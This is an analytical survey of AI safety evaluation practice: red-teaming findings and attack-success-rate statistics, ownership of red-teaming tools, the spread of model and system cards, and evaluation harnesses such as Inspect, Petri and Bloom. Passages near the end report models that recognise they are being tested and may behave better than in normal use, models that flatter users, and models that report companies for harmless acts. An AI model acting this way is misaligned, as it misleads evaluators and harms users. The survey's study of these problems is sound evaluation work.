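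They also test whole products. In a video-processing service, they found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems, and the service's developers updated and isolated it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes a similar case from outside the company, arguing that most red teaming focuses on the model and neglects the system around it.

Microsoft's team favours using both people and software. Software lets them try many more attacks and repeat an attack to measure how often it works. But they found that AI judges were unreliable in specialised fields such as medicine and weapons, and they think only a person can assess how a reply would affect a user in distress. They also report that simple attacks written by hand often work at least as well as the mathematically sophisticated ones on which academic research has concentrated.

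The report is a good answer to the charge that red teaming has no clear purpose, but it offers less evidence of effectiveness. It describes five cases in detail but does not count the faults the team found or compare its results with what another method would have found in the same time. Ordinary security testing might well have caught the outdated video component. The team claims only that repeated rounds of attack and repair make a system harder to break, and acknowledges that no amount of work will make it completely secure.

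Others have tried to standardise the procedure. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, sets out eight phases, from planning to repair. Using the same procedure would make exercises easier to compare, but it would not show that the procedure is good.

### Why success rates rarely compare

Researchers increasingly reduce red teaming to a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often can't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say red teaming studies often do something similar to comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. A comparison is valid only if both rates accurately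 measure the same quantity.

One common difference is the number of tries. If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that appears in 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 10 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. Two studies of the same attack on the same model could therefore report success rates of 1% and 63%.

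The success rate on a single try and the number of tries aren't enough to calculate the success rate over many tries. Suppose researchers test two models with the same 100 harmful requests. The first model complies with each request 1% of the time. The second always complies with one request and never with the other 99. Both have an average success rate of 1% on a single try, but after 100 tries per request, the first model will have complied with about 63 requests and the second with one. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in an experiment with 100 requests. Making a model's replies more random hardly changed the average success rate on a single try, except at the highest settings, but it greatly changed how success was distributed among the requests.

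The judge's accuracy also matters, because more tries give it more chances to mark a safe model as failing. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 99% of requests after 100 tries each. Real judges can be less accurate than that. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared four free tools for automated red teaming and found that they could misclassify as many as 37% of attacks.

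These problems apply to the founding studies. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, while DeepMind's first set of questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The two rates aren't comparable because the methods differed. Anthropic's workers held whole conversations, saw two replies at every turn and rated their own attacks, whereas DeepMind's software asked one question and a classifier judged the reply. Comparisons within Anthropic's study are much more reliable, because the researchers assigned workers to models at random and gave them all the same task.

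A clean result can also mislead. A fault that appears in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a red team would need about 30,000 attempts, yet a product that handles a million such requests a day would show the fault about 100 times in that day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on such rare faults and notes that earlier critics had described the shortage of evidence without calculating its size.

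### Who owns the free tools

Thousands of attempts are practical only with software. Several free programs send large numbers of test inputs to a model and check the replies. They measure how a system handles the attacks someone has put into the program, so a good score is little evidence of how it would handle new ones. The table covers three of the best known, with GitHub star counts from Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026).

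| Tool | Origin | Large company behind it | Stars, November 2026 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Start-up founded in 2024 | OpenAI, from 2026 | 26,998 | Testing an application whenever its developers change it |
| garak | University researcher, 2023 | NVIDIA, by 2024 | 9,967 | Scanning a model for many known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Microsoft, released in 2024 | Microsoft, from the start | 4,777 | Scripting long attacks for a security team |

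Microsoft wrote PyRIT for its own red team and then gave it away. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the team had used it in more than 100 operations, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give a total of just over 80, so one of the two figures may count products rather than operations. Either way, PyRIT has been used heavily inside Microsoft. It has the fewest stars of the three, although one of the world's largest companies has backed it from the beginning.

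Leon Derczynski, of the IT University of Copenhagen, wrote garak during a sabbatical and released it in June 2023. *garak* (2024) explains that he and his co-workers modelled it on Nmap, a program that security specialists use to find out what is running on a network. Garak's "probes" send inputs to a model, and its "detectors" check the replies for signs of failure.

NVIDIA's part in garak grew gradually. When Derczynski presented the tool at a conference in August 2024, he and his co-presenter already worked for NVIDIA, but the code was still in his personal GitHub account. Garak's online discussion group had more than 300 members, according to DEF CON's *Garak*. By that September, he was maintaining garak with a team at NVIDIA, according to IT University of Copenhagen's *ITU researcher develops software to secure Large Language Models*. The code moved to NVIDIA's account in November. Ecosyste.ms,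 which tracks open-source projects, recorded 4,420 GitHub stars for garak in May 2025, and the number has more than doubled since.

Garak had a following before NVIDIA formally took it over, but most of its growth may have come afterwards. It is hard to say how much NVIDIA contributed to that growth, because demand for such tools was rising anyway. The company did pay people to maintain garak, though, and a professor with other duties might have struggled to do that work alone.

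Promptfoo is a clearer case of sponsorship following popularity. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying the company. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 used it each month, and teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it. Even if the company's own figures are generous, Promptfoo had many users before OpenAI owned it. By November, Agent Security Index listed it as part of OpenAI.

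Promptfoo had investors but no large AI company as its sponsor. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that investors had put in more than $23 million, including $18.4 million in July 2025. Promptfoo's founders attribute its growth to demand from businesses, which often could not release an AI product until someone had tested it for security and safety.

GitHub stars are a crude measure, and the three tools serve different people. Many more programmers build applications than work on red teams, so Promptfoo would probably have more stars than PyRIT even if PyRIT were the better tool for its purpose. None of the three gained its position through a published comparison showing that it finds more serious faults than the others.

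OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo may matter more from now on. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents, which would bring the tests to customers who never chose the tool. OpenAI also now maintains software that developers use to test its competitors' models. Webster and D'Angelo have promised that Promptfoo will stay open source and keep working with models from other companies.

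## Why did model cards win over rival documentation formats?

Model cards became the usual way to document an AI model largely because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, built them into its pages. Google sponsored the original proposal, but Microsoft and IBM backed other formats in the same year, so having a large sponsor does not explain why model cards won. The name has spread much further than the proposed contents, and most cards on Hugging Face in 2022 had no limitations section. An experiment that added cards to 42 models measured downloads, not safety.

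### The nine sections

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They suggested nine sections:

- Model details: who made the model, when, which version it is, and its licence.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid.
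- Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might affect performance.
- Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them.
- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the reported results.
- Training data: similar details about the data the model learned from, where the developer can give them.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors.
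- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and what the developer did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know.

The quantitative analyses were the most distinctive part of model cards, because an average can hide a serious fault. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about up to 33% of darker-skinned women. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set, a program that was wrong about 33% of them and 1% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of only 2.6%.

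Mitchell and colleagues made the format easy for companies to accept. They conceded that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and said the model details section should not require anyone to reveal proprietary techniques. They illustrated the format with cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector, but did not test whether reading a card helps people choose models more wisely.

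### Rivals from Microsoft, IBM and Google

| Format | First paper | Main sponsor | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets | March 2018 | Microsoft | A dataset |
| FactSheets | August 2018 | IBM | A complete AI service |
| Model cards | October 2018 | Google | A trained model |
| Data Cards | April 2022 | Google | A dataset |

Datasheets take their name from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset answers questions in seven areas, from why the data was collected to how it will be maintained. "Datasheets for Datasets" had seven authors, four of whom worked at Microsoft Research and three of whom had been at Microsoft for much of the project. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because writing them was meant to make a dataset's creators think about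 what they were doing. Microsoft, Google and IBM all tried datasheets with their product teams, but Gebru and colleagues expected people to write them only where the task fitted into their existing work.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a broader form of documentation, covering the finished service that a customer uses, which may combine several models. A speech translation service, for example, may need one model to recognise words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. The paper notes that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. The researchers, all at IBM Research, modelled the FactSheet on the declarations that suppliers in other industries make when a product meets a standard. They posted their proposal two months before model cards appeared.

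Data Cards came out of the most extensive work with users. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes two years of work at Google on a template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. The researchers made 22 cards with 12 teams, showed drafts to nine outside readers, and surveyed 191 people inside the company about what they needed to know. This is good evidence about what readers want, but it doesn't show that Data Cards help them make fewer mistakes.

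These formats only partly competed with each other. Mitchell and colleagues meant model cards to accompany datasheets, and Pushkarna and colleagues describe Data Cards as a complement to both. The FactSheet is the fairest comparison with the model card, since the two appeared within months of each other, had similar aims and came from very large companies. Yet IBM, which developed the FactSheet, now publishes model cards. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) cite the page for one of IBM's Granite models when they say that model cards are widely used.

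### What Hugging Face changed

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) credits the model card's popularity to its adoption by Hugging Face. The paper does not test this claim, but the way the site works makes it plausible.

Each model on Hugging Face has its own page and folder of files. Programmers conventionally put a project's instructions in a file called README.md, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the site displays this file as the model card. A developer who writes a few lines of ordinary instructions has therefore published a "model card", perhaps without having heard of Mitchell's proposal. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of its online course, says that a card is optional.

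Developers also have a selfish reason to fill in the file's structured header. It lists details such as the model's language, licence and task, which visitors use to filter the site's catalogue, so a model without them is harder to find. The header is also among the easiest parts to produce, because many software libraries write some of it automatically when a developer uploads a model.

Hugging Face also made cards easier to add and edit. It originally kept them in its main code library, where its staff had to review each addition. *All model cards will be migrated to hf.co model repos* (julien-c) announced that cards would move to the models' own pages, where their owners could edit them in a browser. One contributor welcomed the end of the review step. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) dates the move to December 2020 and finds that just under 90% of models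 had a card from then until September 2023, even as the number of models grew enormously. This count covers only models with at least three "likes", so it overstates the share for the whole site.

Hugging Face adopted model cards before it hired Mitchell, the format's first author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, write that Hugging Face introduced its version after the proposal's authors had moved there from Google. But the site already had cards to migrate in December 2020, when Mitchell was still at Google. The dates therefore also help to rule out the explanation that the format spread as RLHF partly did, through researchers taking it with them to new jobs.

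Google had its own tool for writing model cards, which Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* presented to developers. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) searched GitHub for projects that used the toolkit to document a model. They found one, along with another 23 whose developers had followed the model card proposal without the toolkit. Google's sponsorship had made the idea well known, but few developers used its software to write public model cards.

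This is fairly strong evidence that Hugging Face spread the label, but weaker evidence that any format would have done as well there. The model card suited Hugging Face better than the FactSheet because each page covers a single model, while a FactSheet covers a whole service. Mitchell's format was also short and undemanding. Replicate, another company that hosts models, later chose it without needing to match Hugging Face's pages, and its *A new template for model READMEs* describes a default document, inspired by model cards, for new models. If Hugging Face had headed its pages "FactSheet" in 2020, most developers would probably have uploaded the same README files, though this can't be tested.

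### What developers leave out

Bhat and colleagues tested whether calling a document a model card improves its contents. They assembled 132 documents: 50 from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub projects that had chosen to write model cards, 28 from companies, and 30 from GitHub projects that did not mention model cards. They asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it explained when not to use the model.

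On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the recommended information as the GitHub documents that didn't mention cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Companies and the GitHub projects that had chosen the format did better, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with, so their results don't show that the format helped. Across all 132 documents, 32% described uses to avoid and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem.

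The questions recorded only whether a topic appeared, so a vague sentence counted as much as a careful one. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which gives the language but not whether the model suits news reports or casual conversation. Nvidia's card for a program that detects people was specific enough that a developer choosing software for a security camera could act on it. It warned that the program might miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and people in poor light.

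*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face on a far larger scale. On 1 October 2022 the site had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. That is 42.8%, the figure in one of the paper's captions, although its text gives 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards were therefore common among popular models, but they did not necessarily attract users, since well-known organisations tend both to document their models and to have many users.

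The researchers searched each card for keywords that would identify its sections.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Cards covered training more than four times as often as limitations. Developers who reported test results usually gave a single figure for the whole dataset, without the breakdown by group that was Mitchell's main innovation. The share of cards with a section on limitations or evaluation was also falling.

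Convenience explains part of this pattern. About 85% of the sections on environmental impact used standard text from Hugging Face's automatic training tools, which estimated carbon emissions and wrote the result into the card. No such tool could identify who a model might harm. Developers can copy training settings from a program more easily than they can describe a model's faults frankly, which takes thought and may put users off.

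The model card's design may also lead developers to neglect its ethics section. When Gebru and colleagues tested early datasheets with product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section. The researchers then spread those questions among the ones on collecting and using the data. The model card kept a separate ethics section near the end, and Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers neglect it partly because of its position and vagueness.

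Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that shows programmers the missing sections of a model card beside their work. In a study with 16 participants, those with the tool thought more deliberately about ethics and the setting in which people would use the model. The study was small and concerned people writing cards, so it supports Gebru's idea that documentation can make developers reflect, but not the idea that it protects readers.

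### Forty-two new cards

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether a better card changes how much people use a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the average length was nearly 600 words. The team published 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

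For comparison, they picked 92 similar models at random and left them alone. They measured average weekly downloads for three weeks before and three weeks after the change, and divided each model's figures by its earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate. The estimated effect of a card is then

(treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Subtracting the second difference removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic.

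In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the control models did not change significantly. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%) and by 2.4% without them, so the estimated effect was slightly negative.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have masked an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models were measured over the same holiday. The second batch contained only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of its increase. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12% before adjusting for the controls. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that model cards increase use.

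A rise in downloads is not evidence that model cards make use safer, since a good card should sometimes reduce downloads. If a card warned hospitals that a model often misread medical notes, and they chose another one, the first model's downloads would fall and patients would be better off. An experiment on safety would have to give participants a task and several models, show the cards to only some participants, and count how often each group picked an unsuitable model.

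In a related observational study, Schölzel found that a model gained about 20 more likes when its card had a section on risks, after adjusting for lasting differences between models. But developers may add such a section because a model is becoming popular, and Schölzel warns against reading the result as cause and effect.

### More cards, much the same gaps

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a model card, up from 43% three years earlier. The median card had about 238 words. Cards for adapted models tend to be shorter than the original model's and more often use a template or automatic text. Automation has therefore helped the format spread while reducing the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted.

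*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) reports on 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test results. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. These figures are much higher than those for 2022, but the sample was small and a passing mention was enough to count, so ordinary cards may not have improved that much. The paper states that several important topics appeared in fewer than half of the cards, but the only rate it gives below half is for interpretability, at about 20%.

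The audit also found 947 different section names, with information about how to use a model appearing under 97 of them. Readers can hardly compare models if each developer rearranges the format, which undermines the network effect that a shared format should produce. Hugging Face's own software depends on the searchable header, which is much more uniform than the text.

Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% of the cards contained some safety-related information. The amount depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to the number of downloads. Meta and Google, for example, tended to write more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team. This suggests that user demand was not driving better documentation, because if it were, the most popular models should have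 had the fullest cards.

Chae and colleagues mainly complain that much of the information in model cards is useless to people who build on a model. A developer may warn in a card that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying what it tested, how the model failed or what kind of attack made it fail. Many cards also omit which other AI systems supplied training examples or feedback, so users can't tell what faults a model may have picked up from them. This matters more for open-weight models because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them after release. Chae and colleagues propose a new "safety card" to fill these gaps, along with standard rules on acceptable use and licences that can enforce them. Their criticisms are better supported than their proposal, since developers would be just as reluctant to fill in another template.

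### From model card to system card

OpenAI published model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but in 2022 it called the equivalent document for its image generator DALL·E 2 a system card (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, *Model Card Guidebook*, 2022). The new name reflected a wider subject, since a product such as ChatGPT combines a model with filters, instructions and tools, and any of these can make it safer or more dangerous. IBM's researchers had made much the same argument for FactSheets four years earlier. FactSheets lost to model cards, but their central idea returned in system cards, under a name closer to that of model cards.

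Sidhpurwala and colleagues attribute the concept of the system card to Meta, which has published 22 of them to explain to ordinary users how features of Facebook and Instagram work. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same term for long safety reports on their models. Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note, while Google still uses "model card". The documents have also become longer. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed one or two pages, but Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 ran to about 120.

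The labs don't agree on what to put in these documents. Mamirov and colleagues compared recent ones from five companies. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including red teaming by several outside organisations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 described the whole system in the most detail, and covered attempts to cheat during training and the model's welfare. Meta's for Llama 4 gave more space to environmental impact, and xAI's for Grok 4.1 focused on refusals and resistance to attack. Similarly, companies began using the term "red teaming" before they had a shared procedure for it.

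Mamirov and colleagues also had language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models, with extra weight on safety. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Information on deceptive behaviour was worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Some were vision models, for which deception is hardly relevant. The scores also reflect how much a developer wrote, not whether it was true or reassuring.

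The scoring also did not consider whether cards were published on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card, and explained that the first version was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card for it until August. Google and OpenAI evidently felt that they owed the public a reason, which suggests that the system card had become an industry default. But readers who wanted to know the risks of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 before using them had to wait.

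## How did evaluation harnesses from outside the large companies become standard?

Many of the test scores in system cards come from evaluation harnesses. Two of the most widely used came from EleutherAI's volunteers and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI also released one, which got more GitHub stars than EleutherAI's, but in 2026 OpenAI began closing the hosted version and sent its users elsewhere. Developers seem to have adopted shared harnesses mainly to save work and make results easier to compare. There is little sign that they first checked which harness gave the most accurate scores, and in 2023 EleutherAI's gave one of the best open models a score that was far too low.

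### One test, three scores

A harness loads a benchmark's questions, turns each into a prompt, sends it to the model, scores the reply, and saves a log so that someone can check the result later. The benchmark may leave many details open, such as whether to show the model a few solved questions first and how to score a right answer given in the wrong format.

These details caused public confusion in 2023. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of freely available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than Meta had reported on MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran eight models through three programs: the code of the Berkeley team that developed MMLU, Stanford University's HELM, and EleutherAI's harness as it stood that January. The table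 shows four of the models.

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed slightly, but the scoring differed more. The Berkeley code compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM has the model write an answer and checks whether it is the right letter. If the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", HELM marks it wrong, but the Berkeley code still marks it correct if the model ranks the right letter above the other three.

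EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. This can count against long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose the right answer has four words, each with a probability of 50%, and a wrong answer has two, each with a probability of 40%. The right answer has a probability of about 6% and the wrong one has 16%, so the model gets the question wrong. If the harness corrected for length by averaging over the words, the model would get it right.

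Falcon ranked first of the eight models under EleutherAI's harness but third under the other two programs. EleutherAI's own model, GPT-NeoX, scored about 25% under the other programs, which is what guessing would give, and 33% under the harness, but weak models from other developers gained about as much. Contributors to the harness soon changed its version of MMLU to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

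Harnesses still run the same test differently. Epoch AI, a research group, found that four popular harnesses each used a different prompt for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the replies for one of OpenAI's open models, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores on a test this short can vary that much by chance. The choice of harness matters more for agents, because it also determines the tools and instructions the model works with. Changing this part of the harness, called the scaffold, altered scores on a well-known programming benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

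### How a leaderboard spread EleutherAI's harness

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness has been on GitHub since August 2020, according to Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*. The Open LLM Leaderboard gave it a much larger audience in 2023. Lambert, who was involved in the leaderboard early on, recalls in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* that the leaderboard started as an internal tool for evaluating Hugging Face's own experiments. Hugging Face called the leaderboard "just a wrapper" around EleutherAI's software and said it had wanted a program that gathered many tests in one place. The company ran the tests when its computers were otherwise idle.

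About 300,000 people a month were using the leaderboard by the time of its second version, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Developers could run the same free software to see how a model would rank before submitting it. EleutherAI reports that hundreds of papers have used the harness and that dozens of organisations use it internally, including NVIDIA, Cohere and Nous Research. The list is probably a few years old, since it includes Mosaic ML, which Databricks bought in 2023. The harness has outlasted the leaderboard, which Hugging Face retired in 2025 according to Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation software.

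Hugging Face, which had also helped to spread model cards and DPO, became a corporate promoter of the harness, but only about three years after its release and only once the company had a use for it.

Stanford's HELM, released in 2022, covered more kinds of tests from the start but was more cumbersome. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) introduced a lighter version inspired by the simplicity of Hugging Face's leaderboard. Unlike that leaderboard, it included closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

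Stanford has mostly used HELM to check results reported by others. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models on MMLU with the same prompts for every model except Claude, published all the prompts and answers, and compared the results with the developers' own. Stanford has since added an Arabic leaderboard. HELM's influence seems to come more from the results Stanford publishes than from other organisations running the software.

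### What became of OpenAI Evals

OpenAI, the most famous sponsor in the field, released Evals in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. Evals was a free harness with a public collection of tests. In August 2025 it had 16,478 GitHub stars and EleutherAI's harness had 9,415, according to *lm-evaluation-harness*, a page on a site that compares programming tools. EleutherAI's harness has since passed 14,000 stars.

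OpenAI also built a hosted version, which customers used through its website. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close this version. Customers would be unable to edit their tests from 31 October, and the service would shut down on 30 November. The notice does not cover the free code on GitHub.

OpenAI (2026) advised customers to move from the hosted version of Evals to Promptfoo, a testing tool whose maker it had agreed to buy that March. Promptfoo keeps each test in a file that developers can store with their code and run on their own computers, whereas hosted Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform. Customers have to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI warned that some scores may not match the old ones.

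OpenAI's name clearly drew attention to Evals, but it didn't make Evals the common standard, even inside OpenAI, which also used other programs for its own work. Two of the four programs in Epoch AI's comparison come from OpenAI, and neither is Evals. The two also differ from each other in their prompts and randomness settings.

### Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024. An Inspect test consists of a dataset of problems, a "solver" that gets the model to attempt them, and a scorer. The solver can be a simple prompt or a complete agent with tools.

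Inspect works particularly well for the riskier tests of agents. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester has to let it run programs in a sandbox, an enclosed space where it can do no damage. UK AISI explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. Inspect and EleutherAI's tool are both called evaluation harnesses, but EleutherAI's is mainly for question-and-answer tests, so the two compete less than one might expect.

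| Harness | Origin | Named users |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI, 2020 | NVIDIA, Cohere, Nous Research; Hugging Face's leaderboard until 2025 |
| HELM | Stanford, 2022 | Mainly Stanford itself |
| OpenAI Evals | OpenAI, 2023 | Customers of the hosted version, which OpenAI is closing |
| Inspect | UK AISI, 2024 | UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR, Apollo Research; Anthropic through Petri |

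According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made tests. Other organisations have built tools on Inspect, such as Docent, the non-profit Transluce's program for searching records of what agents did.

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, replaced its own software, Vivaria, with Inspect. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared five models on the same tasks in both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect. METR suspected that these models were sensitive to differences in the scaffold, including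 the prompts. On a newer set of tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons in both systems.

The difference matters for safety because a harness that gets less out of a model than it can do may make a dangerous model look harmless. METR moved to Inspect anyway, so getting the most out of every model can't have been its only criterion. It now runs its evaluations on *Hawk*, its own cloud platform built around Inspect.

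### Apollo Research's three-month trial

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, made the same move earlier and gave its reasons in more detail. It had spent about a year developing its own harness and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In November 2024, after trying Inspect for three months, it announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would abandon that harness and build all new tests in Inspect.

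Apollo's general arguments for a shared harness nearly all concerned collaboration. Several teams were separately solving the same problems, such as how to build a secure sandbox. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests into the formats its partners used. Teams that use the same software can read one another's code and discuss methods more easily. Apollo also believed the field needed good free tools and wanted to help build them.

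Apollo had several arguments against switching to Inspect. Its own harness did only what Apollo needed, which made it efficient. It was also stricter about type safety, a way of catching certain programming errors early. With Inspect, Apollo would have to accept other people's design decisions and wait longer for new features. Moving the old tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

The trial persuaded Apollo that Inspect was worth these costs. Inspect ran Apollo's existing tests at scale with some problems, none of which looked permanent. It had features that Apollo's harness lacked, such as tools for browsing the web, and Apollo expected it to gain others that "would take us months to build ourselves". Inspect's developers often answered difficult questions within hours and sometimes added a feature by the next morning. Apollo also expected them to maintain the software for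 at least a few years.

Apollo tried Inspect on its own work before committing to it, so this was not an information cascade. But it also gave weight to other people's choices. It wrote that many independent researchers already used Inspect by default, and called it the obvious "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Apollo expected the switch to be worthwhile in any case, and more so if others followed. So both quality and network effects contributed, and Apollo's account doesn't show whether quality alone would have been enough.

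Apollo used "quality" to mean that the software was useful and well supported. It did not report that Inspect measured deception more accurately than Apollo's own harness. The trial is also weak evidence that Inspect is better than other shared harnesses, because Apollo was deciding only whether to replace its own.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates much of the work of designing a safety test. The Decoder reported at the time that Petri was based on Inspect, so one of the largest AI companies had built its tool on a government's software.

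A researcher using Petri writes a seed, which is a short description of a situation. One seed tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. A second AI model, the auditor, invents the user, writes the instructions and carries on the conversation. It can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 kinds of behaviour to score.

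In the tool's first demonstration, Anthropic used 111 seeds to test 14 models. Some models tried to report companies for wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic cautioned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate that it was being tested made precise comparisons difficult.

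A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies, more realistic seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together they cut the rate at which Claude models appeared to recognise the test by a median of 47%. But the researchers had worked on cases in which a model said it was being tested, and they had no firm evidence on models that noticed without saying so. The changes also made some of the temptations to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, which could make those models look better behaved.

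Bloom, which followed in December 2025, measures a single behaviour in depth. Its four automated stages identify what the behaviour involves, generate situations that might provoke it, run them with the model, and score the results from 1 to 10 (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025).

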